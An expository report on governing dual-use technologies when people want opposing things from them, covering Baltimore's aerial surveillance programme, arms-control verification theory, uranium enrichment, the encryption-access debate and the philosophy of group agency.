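# Governing dual-use technology when society holds competing aims for it

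## What dual use means and how people come to disagree about it

A dual-use technology can serve two kinds of purpose, and people who want one often have reason to fear the other. Nuclear fission is used in both power stations and bombs, and the chemical process that fixes nitrogen for fertiliser is also used in making explosives. Governing such a technology means deciding who may have it, what they may do with it and who checks up on them. This is hard even when everybody agrees which purposes are bad, and harder when people in the same society want opposing things from the same technology. This report examines that kind of disagreement and what institutions can do about it.

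### Three senses of the term

In law, "dual-use" usually means having both civilian and military uses. Most industrial countries keep lists of goods that firms may not export without a licence because a foreign army could use them, such as the image intensifiers in night-vision goggles. This definition does not imply that the military use is the bad one. Most people who live under air-defence radar are glad to have it, and a civilian activity such as a careless drug trial can do harm.

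Bioethicists, by contrast, call a discovery dual-use when someone could use it to do harm as well as good, whether that person is a soldier or a civilian acting alone, such as a poisoner.

In the widest sense, a technology is dual-use if it can be put to both a use that some people value and a use that some people want prevented, without any assumption about which use is good. These may even be the same use, valued by some people and opposed by others, in which case "dual" refers to the aims rather than the applications. Aims compete when different people or groups hold them and no one can fully serve them all with the same technology.

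People new to this definition often object that it also covers kitchen knives. It does, along with bleach, rented vans and nearly everything else, so the label alone doesn't tell a legislator what to regulate. But technologies differ enormously in power (how much good or harm a single use can do), reach (how many people one user can affect at once), ease of misuse (how much skill, money and luck a misuser needs) and distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use). Someone with a knife can attack one person at a time, and everyone agrees afterwards that it was a crime, so societies can allow knives and rely on punishing people who stab others. Someone who releases an engineered pathogen may reach people on other continents, and punishment comes too late to help them. A camera that films a whole city injures nobody, but its reach is vast, and once the footage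 is on a server, a misuser only needs to look something up. These differences explain why knives and pathogens call for different rules, although there is no agreed scale for measuring any of them.

### The standard dilemma and the agreement behind it

The best-known statement of the dual-use problem comes from research on dangerous biology. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) describes a dilemma that arises because the same research can sometimes be used for harm as well as good. A scientist who promotes health may also supply the means to kill innocent people. *Governance of dual-use research* (Selgelid, 2009) describes the problem in much the same way, as well-intentioned science whose results can be used to do harm.

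In some dual-use disputes, the parties agree on which uses are proper and which are misuse. They all oppose killing innocent people, for example, but face a real dilemma over how much useful science to give up for how much less risk. Disputes over research on human embryos are different. One person sees a route to treatments and another sees the destruction of human life, and the second person's objection applies in full even when the research goes exactly to plan. A rule that perfectly separated proper use from misuse would not settle this dispute, because the two people disagree about which uses are proper.

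### The planes over Baltimore

A police programme in Baltimore, Maryland, illustrates such a dispute. Most of the facts come from a 2021 federal appeals ruling, the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*.

Persistent Surveillance Systems, a company in Ohio, flies light aircraft with wide-angle cameras over cities. The method came from the Iraq war, where American forces used an airborne camera system called Angel Fire to try to trace roadside bombs back to the people who planted them. Ross McNutt, the retired US Air Force officer who founded the company, had earlier worked on that system. The method is almost the same for a street shooting. An analyst finds the shooting in the recording, then plays the images backwards to see where the gunman came from and forwards to see where he went.

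Baltimore's police first tried aerial surveillance in 2016 without telling the public. *Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (Cotten, Wasileski and colleagues, 2020) reports that many of the city's elected officials weren't told either. The press found out in August, and the flights stopped after an outcry. The National Policing Institute (2017) reviewed the flights and concluded that the technique might help clear more crimes and cut the cost of investigations, but it wanted a more rigorous evaluation.

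In December 2019, Commissioner Michael Harrison, who had called himself sceptical two months earlier, publicly announced that the planes would return for a six-month trial. The police held one public meeting in March 2020, cancelled two more because of the pandemic, and streamed their presentation on Facebook instead. The city's Board of Estimates approved the contract the day after the last stream. Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropic organisation, covered the cost, initially $3,690,667.

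The cameras took one image every second, each covering about 32 square miles. In good weather the planes were to cover around 90% of the city for some twelve hours a day. A person on the ground appeared as a single pixel. The company's analysts worked on request, for four kinds of crime (murder and attempted murder, shootings with injury, armed robbery, and carjacking). They could report where the people at a crime scene had been, where they went next, whom they met, and where those people then went. To identify people, they could link the tracks to street cameras and licence-plate readers. Only the contract limited flights to daylight and resolution to one pixel per person, since the camera itself imposed neither limit.

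Support was broad. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who wrote the main dissent in the Fourth Circuit, lists as supporters the governor, the city's chamber of commerce, the Greater Baltimore Committee of business and civic leaders, and a convention of more than 100 Baptist churches, many of them in neighbourhoods that violent crime had damaged. These supporters wanted somebody to find the city's killers. Baltimore had 348 murders in 2019 and 335 in 2020, and its police cleared only about a third of the 2019 killings.

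The people who sued also cared about the killings. Erricka Bridgeford, one of the plaintiffs, runs an anti-violence campaign and goes to the scenes of shootings as soon as she can, which made her more likely than most residents to appear in the footage. Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, the community group the case is named after, rejected the idea that more policing solves every urban problem and saw unaccountable policing as itself a source of instability. The cameras also raised political concerns. The Pulitzer Center reported that they had widely captured that summer's Black Lives Matter protests.

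Cotten and colleagues surveyed 844 residents in June and July 2020. Of those who had heard of the programme, 55% supported it, 27% did not and 9% were unsure. About 35% of respondents under 35 were in favour, compared with about 74% of those aged 65 and over. White respondents were more likely than Black respondents to think that the planes violated their privacy, in both high-crime and low-crime areas. The team drew three quarters of its addresses from the areas most affected by violent crime and did not weight the answers, so the 55% figure does not estimate support across the whole city. Opinion had barely changed when the Schaefer Center for Public Policy (2021) asked 356 residents again the next spring, after the flights had ended, with 55.9% for the planes and 28.1% against.

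According to RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small...* (2021), the trial was designed for three planes but began with one, added a second nearly two months in, and never got the third. The planes yielded evidence on only 10% of the crimes they were meant to help with. Among cases that police had not solved within a day, those with aerial evidence had a clearance rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. The researchers estimated that this meant perhaps 11 extra crimes solved. They declined to say whether the programme worked overall because, for instance, criminals might have switched to operating at night. Checking that required citywide figures, which they planned to analyse by April 2022.

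The findings on civil liberties were worse. The city had promised to keep images for only 45 days. *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Program*, by the Policing Project at New York University, found that the programme had kept all images indefinitely for the first three months and still kept most of them afterwards. The audit also found that analysts had watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and followed one vehicle over three days and through eleven stops.

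A new mayor who opposed the planes took office in December 2020, and in February the city cancelled the contract and announced that it had deleted most of the images. The lawsuit continued because the city had kept 14.2% of them, tied to about 200 cases. In June 2021 the Fourth Circuit ruled for the plaintiffs by eight votes to seven. Chief Judge Roger Gregory based the majority opinion on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain the location history of someone's phone. He reasoned that a record of everyone's movements over 45 days lets police work out habits and associations that no single sighting would reveal. Consulting that record is therefore a search, and doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The pixels gave people little protection. In research that the plaintiffs submitted, four random points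 in a phone's location history were enough to single out 95% of users. Wilkinson thought the case was moot and the comparison with phones exaggerated, because aerial tracks usually lasted a few hours at most. Only five of the seven dissenters signed the part of his opinion that defended the programme as constitutional.

### Four sources of conflict

These disputes involve at least four disagreements, over interests, beliefs, values and standing. Calling them all "privacy against security" obscures the differences, which matter because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

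Some of the conflict was over interests, meaning who gained and who lost. The company gained a contract, and the city got a trial that its taxpayers did not have to fund. Many of the benefits and burdens fell on the same residents. According to reporting that Judge James Wynn cites in his concurrence, about 99% of the flights centred on the mostly Black neighbourhoods of East and West Baltimore, where people had the most to gain from solved murders but were also watched the most. Conflicts over interests are, at least in principle, the easiest kind to resolve, because the parties can bargain, share the gains or compensate the losers. A former councilwoman who supported the programme pointed out that residents could get jobs as the analysts, which would compensate them in a small way.

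People also held conflicting beliefs, mainly about how well the planes worked and how likely misuse was. Virology offers a purer example of such a conflict. In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. American government advisers first recommended that the journals leave out the methods, then changed their minds after participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. Everyone involved wanted to avoid a pandemic, but they disagreed about how dangerous the altered virus was and how much publication would add to the danger. Resolving a conflict of beliefs takes evidence from someone both sides trust, and preferably an agreement beforehand on what result would count. Baltimore arranged for the evaluators but had no such agreement, so a supporter can cite the 7 points and ask what three planes would have done,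 while an opponent can divide the contract price by the 11 extra crimes solved and get roughly $335,000 per crime.

Even who was misinformed was hard to settle, because worried residents were wrong about what the footage showed but closer to right about what the programme could do. Cotten and colleagues counted two beliefs as false that probably fed fears about privacy: that the planes could track people in real time (held by 56% of respondents who knew of the programme) and that anyone could identify a person from the footage (45%). But the contract allowed real-time support in emergencies if the commissioner requested it in writing, and the appeals court found that police could often work out who a dot in the footage was by combining the tracks with other data.

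Even if the evidence had been perfect and both sides had accepted it, a conflict of values would remain, because people would still disagree about what counts as harm. One resident might think the harm begins when somebody looks at her track without good reason, while another thinks it begins with the recording, whether or not anyone looks. More research on clearance rates would not settle that disagreement, and offering money would help only a little, since people who regard something as a right tend to take an offer of payment as an insult. Such a conflict could end if one side changed its mind, if both sides accepted a set of terms for their own reasons, or if each could live by its own view. The planes made the last of these very hard, because a person can decline to carry a phone but cannot remove her street from an image of 32 square miles.

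Finally, people can disagree about standing, meaning who is entitled to decide. The 2016 outcry was partly about this, and residents who might have accepted the planes could well object to learning of them from the press. In 2020 a police commissioner, a foundation that provided money and the Board of Estimates all had a say, followed by a new mayor and then fifteen federal judges. Wilkinson wrote that he had no problem with the programme ending but a big problem with a court ending it rather than Baltimore's citizens. Gregory answered in his concurrence that the court could judge only the law in front of it, not who speaks for "the community". Settling a conflict over standing requires a procedure that the parties accepted before they knew who would win. If they also disagree about the procedure, the same dispute recurs over who is entitled to choose it.

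It is easy to misjudge why people disagree. Cotten and colleagues advised the police to communicate more and correct mistaken impressions. That is sound advice for a conflict of beliefs, and many of the doubters did complain of too little information. But the most common objection, given by 54% of those who were opposed or unsure, was that the programme violated privacy. Better information might have persuaded some of them, but others presumably understood the programme and disliked it.

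### Why the disagreement may last

Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, held that conflicts of value are a permanent part of life. On his view, which philosophers call value pluralism, there are many genuine goods, such as liberty, security, equality and mercy. These goods conflict, and there is no single value in which they can all be measured. Someone who chooses well between two of them still loses something real. Berlin did not conclude that all choices are equally good. His view allows for trade-offs, such as accepting a camera in a shop, but denies that there is always a correct rate at which to trade one good for another. Some respondents in the Baltimore survey did not support the planes overall but supported using them against murder and robbery. A pluralist would attribute this to the pull of both goods rather than to muddled thinking.

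The American political philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free institutions naturally produce lasting disagreement among people who reason well and in good faith. He called this condition reasonable pluralism. It arises, he thought, because evidence is complicated and conflicting, people weigh the same considerations differently, important concepts are vague in hard cases, and everyone's judgement is shaped by different experiences. If he is right, a government could get unanimity only by force, and a plan that depends on everyone agreeing will never go ahead. Rawls was thinking mainly of religions and whole philosophies of life. Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people differ just as reasonably about justice and rights, and Baltimore looks more like that kind of disagreement. The judges were applying the same constitution to the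 same record of under a hundred pages, and they still could not agree what a right to be free from unreasonable searches required.

### Three blocs and three policies

The real dispute had too many sides to reason about at once, so a simplified version is useful. Its three blocs are invented, and many Baltimore residents would fit into none of them.

Members of the security bloc want violent crimes solved and want the police to have the planes. They dread the same footage in the hands of a gang that is looking for a witness. Members of the liberties bloc want nobody to keep a record of where everyone goes, and a record that only the police can consult alarms them most of all. Members of the business bloc want a market. Insurers, retailers and traffic planners might all pay for a second-by-second map of a city, and the bloc sees no reason why the police should be the only customer. (Baltimore's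 actual business leaders argued for police use.)

The blocs are choosing among three policies. Under a ban, nobody may fly wide-area cameras over the city. Under "police only", only the police may use them, and only to investigate a short list of serious crimes. Under open sale, the operator may sell images to any paying customer, including the police. Each bloc has an obvious favourite and a second choice, and the second choices matter a good deal once the blocs try to settle the question by voting.

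## How far the uses of a technology can be separated

A policy such as "police only" assumes that a city can let detectives trace a gunman's car while preventing anyone from tracing a witness or a protester. This works only if people can tell the two uses apart and stop one without stopping the other. People with opposed aims can then each have most of what they want from the same technology. With uranium, for example, people who want electricity get it, and people who fear the bomb get inspectors at the plant. If either condition fails, society has to accept both uses or give up both, and some people don't get what they wanted.

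Separation doesn't help people who object to the permitted use itself, as opponents of embryo research do.

### Detection and disclosure

The most systematic work on this question concerns weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states limit some weapons by treaty and not others. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use by itself cannot explain the difference. They look instead at what a government must learn before it can trust a treaty, and what it must reveal so that others can trust it.

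A government that limits its own weapons wants to know that its rival is doing the same. It can spy, which is expensive and often inconclusive, or it can ask to send inspectors. But the rival knows that inspectors will see more than they need to check compliance. An agreement therefore has to yield enough information to catch cheating without exposing so much that one side would rather have no agreement.

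The harder it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, the harder it is to catch cheating and the closer inspectors have to get. Vaynman and Volpe assess this distinguishability by asking whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter because it has guns and armour that no freighter carries. The nerve agent sarin is harder to tell from the industrial chemical ethylene glycol because both are clear, odourless liquids.

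Integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines how much an inspection reveals. Suppose two countries ban armed drones, and inspectors check a civilian drone factory for them. The inspectors will also see power systems that foreign competitors would want to copy, and they will learn how many military drones of other kinds the country could build in a war, which would help an enemy choose what to bomb. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals less because the plant has so little connection to other military or civilian activity. Vaynman and Volpe also count low unit cost towards integration, because cheap technologies tend to spread.

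The two scales give four combinations:

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Niche technology** | Few obstacles to a treaty (long-range missiles after 1970) | Close inspection needed, but tolerable (nuclear technology) |
| **Widespread technology** | Inspection risky, but little needed (warships) | Close inspection needed and intolerable: the "dead zone" (anti-satellite weapons) |

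Long-range missiles are a particularly useful case because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets while the two main rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and facilities as the missile force. Washington therefore asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. Later, the missiles went into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept launching from well-known open sites. By 1971 American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Other scholars give more credit to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the analysts' 1971 estimate focused on how the rockets themselves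 had diverged.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because intelligence services could recognise heavy guns and armour for themselves, so nobody had to open a shipyard to a rival. Nuclear technology needed inspectors, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. Governments accepted them partly because the damage inspections could do was limited. When West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, they had nuclear secrets in mind.

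Space technology moved in the opposite direction from missiles. Early satellites did few things and were easy to identify. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to wreck it, and armies and shipping companies had both come to depend on satellites. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, and that disclosing information through inspections could be an unacceptable risk. Space technology was by then in the dead zone, where neither side will accept the only monitoring that would work.

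### How well the evidence fits

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 and divided some by period, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode they rated the technology's attributes, weighed them to give a "high" or "low" score on each scale, and read the records to see what had shaped or blocked an agreement. They left out components and production methods, such as semiconductors and industrial machinery. They explain in an online appendix that including these would have made the theory look stronger, because most are widespread, have military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, and are not covered by any treaty, but states had little reason to limit them anyway.

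They find strong support for the theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one and neither support nor contradiction in five. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the same researchers drew the categories, rated the technologies and judged the fit, and some of their predictions are loose. For niche technologies whose uses are hard to distinguish, they count three different outcomes as strong support: a chemical weapons treaty with intrusive inspections, a 1925 agreement with no inspections, and the failed missile talks of the 1960s. They give a reason for each. The 1925 agreement, for instance, banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is easy to observe. But it is hard to say what outcome would have counted against the theory.

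Vaynman and Volpe make a sharper prediction for the dead zone, that there will be no effective agreement. Only five cases fall in it: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The data set records attempts to limit drones, cyber weapons and space technology but none to limit motor vehicles, yet it lists motor vehicles as strong support for the prediction. States did sign a biological weapons treaty in 1972, but Vaynman and Volpe still count that case as moderate support, because the treaty had no means of verification and the Soviet Union broke it in ways that others struggled to detect.

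Chemicals also fit awkwardly, because they get the same scores as modern biotechnology (hard to distinguish, niche in the armed forces, widespread in the economy) but sit in a different cell. Vaynman and Volpe placed the two according to whether military or commercial worries had dominated the negotiations. The chemical industry had mature products, fewer valuable secrets and long experience of regulation, and governments persuaded it to accept inspectors. Biotechnology firms had many secrets to protect from competitors and strongly opposed inspections. This account is plausible, but it assigns technologies to cells based on the negotiations that the cells are supposed to explain.

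The five neutral episodes are less troubling. Three concern bans that the winners of wars imposed on the losers, covering airships, torpedoes and railcars for heavy guns. In the other two, which concern early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, states had other reasons not to want a treaty.

A signed treaty is weak evidence that anyone can tell a technology's permitted uses from its prohibited ones, because many treaties include no oversight. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had none.

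Vaynman and Volpe hold politics constant, including the balance of power and each side's wish for a deal, to isolate the effect of technology. They don't claim that technology decides everything. In real negotiations, politics also determines how much doubt is tolerable. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviets offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven, but no seismologist had derived either number. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

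### The same problem inside one society

The theory is about governments that bargain with each other and answer to no higher authority. A domestic regulator, unlike treaty inspectors, can enter a laboratory without the owner's agreement and prosecute an owner who lies. It also usually faces weaker opponents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets domestic rules aside and plans for states that might spend billions of dollars on cheating, which few companies could do.

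The tension between detection and disclosure still applies. To check that analysts in Baltimore traced only suspects, an auditor would have to see everyone they traced, including innocent people. A company may resist an audit to protect trade secrets rather than national security, as the biotechnology firms did. A regulator also has less of an advantage when it is checking part of the state, such as a police department.

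The scale of distinguishability can also be applied to permitted and forbidden uses instead of military and civilian ones. Wide-area cameras would do badly on Vaynman and Volpe's four tests. The same footage shows where a killer or a protester went, and the same analyst at the same desk can switch between following one and the other in seconds. But the technology was still niche, with one company, a handful of aircraft and one set of servers. That would put it in the same category as nuclear power, where intrusive inspection is both necessary and bearable. Frequent outside audits would have been the obvious remedy, at least for residents who objected to misuse rather than to the recording itself.

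### Biotechnology and AI on the two scales

The uses of biotechnology have been hard to tell apart throughout its history, because research on a pathogen for defence looks much like research for attack. Its use has become more widespread, however. Vaynman and Volpe date the main expansion to the 1970s, when scientists learned to modify organisms genetically, and by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Daley notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. He adds that political disputes, including those over export controls and biodefence, also helped to defeat attempts at inspection.

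Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that arms control for artificial intelligence would face "insurmountable challenges". An observer would need access to a system's inner workings to learn what it is for, and that access could reveal much about other weapons and products. They suggested that states regulate behaviour instead of possession, but conceded that a government could then respond only after the damage was done.

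*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also calls military and civilian AI "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, thinks the US and Chinese governments both make a category error by treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap. Wan and colleagues compare military AI to biological agents because people can develop it on civilian hardware and repurpose a logistics model to choose targets.

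These arguments are strongest against a ban on AI as a whole. CNAS (2022), another think tank in Washington, thought that a ban on every military application was probably infeasible but that states might still prohibit particular uses, much as they had banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Such a laser is a far narrower target than "military AI", and an observer can recognise what it does. How far the uses of AI can be separated depends a great deal on which use someone wants to stop.

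How far uses can be separated also depends on which stage of the work an inspector watches. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a set amount of computing. A large data centre is easier to find than a fermenter because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But the same machines may serve a hospital, an advertising firm and an intelligence agency. A monitor could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would identify large runs without showing whether they were peaceful or military. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds many proposed monitoring methods but little clarity on how to combine them without creating new weaknesses.

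### Uranium has a number

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to about 3 to 5%, while weapons designers want about 90%. An inspector can measure a sample and tell which side of the gap it falls on. Someone who wants electricity gives up very little by agreeing to stay on the lower side.

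*The Tragedy of Productivity* rates the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as separable by enrichment level, while Vaynman and Volpe rate them as hard to distinguish. Both are partly right. The enrichment level can be measured, but inspectors have to be let in to measure it, because a plant that enriches uranium to 4% can look from outside just like one that enriches it to 90%. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that checking a centrifuge plant would require constant access to the perimeter of the buildings, and measurements of the electricity and uranium going in and the product and waste coming out.

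The gap in percentages also exaggerates the distance to a bomb. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 4%, an idealised plant that loses none of those 7 must remove about 825 of the others, leaving 175 atoms. To reach 90%, it needs to remove only about 167 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, but under typical assumptions, enriching uranium to 4% takes around three quarters of the separation work needed for weapons-grade material, and enriching it to 20% takes around nine tenths. The measurement gives a clear warning, but perhaps little time to act on it. Some users above the gap are also legitimate, such as the American navy, which runs its submarines on weapons-grade uranium.

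### Encryption has none

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It works the same way for a bank, a journalist's source and a man trading images of child abuse, and nothing in the scrambled message reveals which kind of user sent it. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in the conversation hold the keys. The company that carries the messages cannot read them, so a warrant served on the company produces no readable messages.

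Police would settle for a different separation, between readers, that let an officer with a warrant read encrypted communications but no other outsider. The American government tried to build this with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls and the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies were each to hold half of a copy. With every call, the chip also sent a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with a wiretap order could record the call, identify the chip, get both halves of its key and decrypt the conversation.

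In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the Clipper chip, which the US government had designed to encrypt phone calls while keeping its own ability to decrypt them. Each chip sent a block of data that the government needed for decryption, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until a false one passed, and then use the government's encryption without giving the government access. Few people outside government wanted the phones, since they could get encryption software to which the government held no key, and the plan had been abandoned by 1996.

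Blaze was also among the fifteen security specialists who wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the best-known argument against such access. Modern messaging systems delete each key soon after using it, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Police access would require keeping the keys or adding another way to decrypt messages. It would also add complexity, a source of many security flaws, and make whoever held the means of access a target for hostile intelligence services. Abelson and colleagues also asked which governments would be given access, since a company that sells phones in a hundred countries would get requests from the police in all of them.

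Hackers have targeted wiretapping systems before. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other people. In 2024 American officials found that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies, reaching systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps.

Law enforcement officials have serious replies. James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued in 2014 that encryption was putting evidence beyond the reach of judges as well as police, a result no legislature had chosen. Rod Rosenstein, the US deputy attorney general, observed in 2017 that companies already guard very powerful keys, such as those that authenticate software updates for millions of phones, suggesting that they could also protect keys for police access. The usual answer is that a company uses its update keys rarely and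 under its own control, while police would want access thousands of times a year. In Britain, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the intelligence agency GCHQ proposed in 2018 that a provider silently add an officer to a suspect's chat without changing the encryption. Critics replied that the provider would then have to deceive users about who was in the conversation, so nobody could trust what the app showed them.

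How much police lose to encryption is uncertain. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had badly overcounted. Investigators can still learn who contacted whom, or break into a suspect's phone, as the FBI did in 2016 with outside help after Apple refused to write software for the purpose. Breaking into phones one at a time is slow and expensive, which frustrates detectives but makes it hard to do to everyone. In practice, that expense separates targeted from mass surveillance better than any of the proposed keys.

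The British government kept seeking access. In early 2025 the press reported that it had secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted cloud backups, including those of users abroad. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the press reported a new order confined to British users. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also allows the regulator to require messaging services to look for child abuse material, although ministers said during the bill's passage that the regulator would use this power only once such searches were technically feasible.

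In the European Union, the dispute is about scanning. The European Commission proposed in 2022 that authorities should be able to order services to detect child abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Phones would have to inspect messages before encrypting them, which would leave the cipher intact but defeat much of its purpose. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encryption. The member states were deadlocked until November 2025, when they agreed on a position without compulsory scanning, which they then had to negotiate with the Parliament. By the end of 2025, neither the British government nor the EU had found a form of access that security specialists generally accepted as safe. Finding one would not fully settle the dispute, because some people object to the state being able to read everything, whatever limits it promises to observe.

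### Building the separation in

The missiles of the 1960s became easier to tell from space rockets because of how armies built and deployed them. Designers can therefore sometimes deliberately make a technology's uses easier to tell apart.

The American government tried to separate military from civilian uses of GPS by deliberately degrading the civilian signal. Until May 2000, the receivers that sailors, hikers and other civilians used could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, while the armed forces had an accurate signal. But engineers worked out how to correct the error using ground stations at known locations, and the US Coast Guard, itself part of the government, broadcast corrections to ships. Well before President Clinton ended the policy, it had stopped doing much to deny an enemy accurate positions.

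Research reactors are a more successful example of separating uses. Many of them used to run on weapons-grade uranium. Since 1978 an American programme has helped operators switch to uranium enriched to below 20%, and engineers have developed denser fuels that make up for most of the lost performance. Conversion took decades, and some high-performance reactors still haven't switched. But the new fuel is much less useful for a bomb if stolen, and this protection doesn't depend on guards judging anyone's intentions.

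Where the technology itself offers no way to distinguish users, an institution may do so through access tiers, which give some people more access than others. In the 2011 bird flu dispute, the American advisers who wanted the methods kept out of journals still wanted to share them with researchers who needed them, but nobody could set up a workable selection system quickly enough. Tiers also shift the dispute to whoever grants access, who may admit a gang with a friend in the police department and turn away an honest scientist at an obscure university.

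Logging is cheaper and interferes less with people's work, since it records what they do without blocking it. It deters only those who expect someone to read the log. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general disclosed twelve cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. One man had spied on women's phone calls for about five years before one of them, with whom he was having an affair, told a colleague she was suspicious. A detailed log also records who was watched, which conflicts with the aim of having fewer such records, if that was the aim.

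Some proposals for AI try to make military and civilian uses separable from the start. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, and companies would join to gain access to government markets. This would help only if converting a civilian system were slow or conspicuous. If an army could copy a civilian model and retrain it in secret, the watermark would identify only the systems of those who complied.

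*AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes narrower inspections that would check only whether a machine such as a drone contains AI that could control regulated functions. Inspectors would not have to understand everything the drone can do. Daley wants the monitoring of data centres to have a similar property, which he calls filterability. Inspectors should receive proof of compliance separately from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what they collected and kept. He considers it unproven that this can work against a hostile state. Cryptographers have reduced how much information leaks in small test problems, but a rival can combine even a narrow answer with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements, and can store it all for better analysis later. The inspected state then restricts access, the other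 side grows more suspicious and asks for more, and a better monitoring tool may leave the two with less they can agree on.

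## When a group counts as an agent, and whether a society does

When historians write that Washington asked for inspections and Moscow refused, readers know what they mean. The sentence "society has decided that the police may film the city" has the same grammar, but it is much less clear who decided. A person can want two incompatible things from a technology, think it over and choose one. If a society is an agent in the same sense, its competing aims are the conflicting wants of a single agent. If it isn't, some of its members make the choice and the rest have to accept it.

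### What makes something an agent

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives the best-known account of when a group is an agent. It begins with a small robot on a table top that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and stands them up. The robot has internal states that represent how things are (this cylinder is lying down), others that specify how things should be (cylinders upright), and the capacity to act on the two together. These features are enough to make it a very simple agent, even without consciousness or a brain.

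An agent has to be roughly rational, and *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes what this involves. When an agent meets evidence against a belief, it must tend to drop the belief. If it learns that a belief implies a further claim, it must accept the claim or give up the belief. If it wants a result and thinks an act will bring it about, it must tend to act, other things being equal. People fail these tests every day and remain agents, but if a system failed them constantly, explaining its behaviour by its beliefs and desires would be pointless.

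Pettit thinks some groups count as agents, although odd ones. They rely on their members' eyes and memory. They record verdicts rather than degrees of confidence, and usually only on matters relevant to their purpose. For example, a nuclear licensing board can have a view on a reactor design and none on embryo research.

### Crowds, joint efforts and group agents

Many people can together change how a technology is used without any of them intending to. Millions bought mobile phones to talk to their families, and in doing so created the location records that police consulted in *Carpenter*. Pettit calls such a group an aggregate and gives the example of pedestrians on a street.

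The British philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that all talk of what groups believe and want was shorthand for facts about their members taken together. On his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that most workers are. Pettit replies that this gives no reason to count the working class as an agent in addition to the workers. If it did, there would be just as much reason to count every subset of workers who happen to agree about something.

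People can also do something together on purpose. The American philosopher Michael Bratman analysed joint action between two people. Each intends that they do the thing together, partly because the other does, and both know this. The fifteen security specialists who wrote *Keys Under Doormats* presumably worked in roughly this way. They needed a common plan for one paper. Afterwards the group had no position to maintain, so each of them could say anything about encryption.

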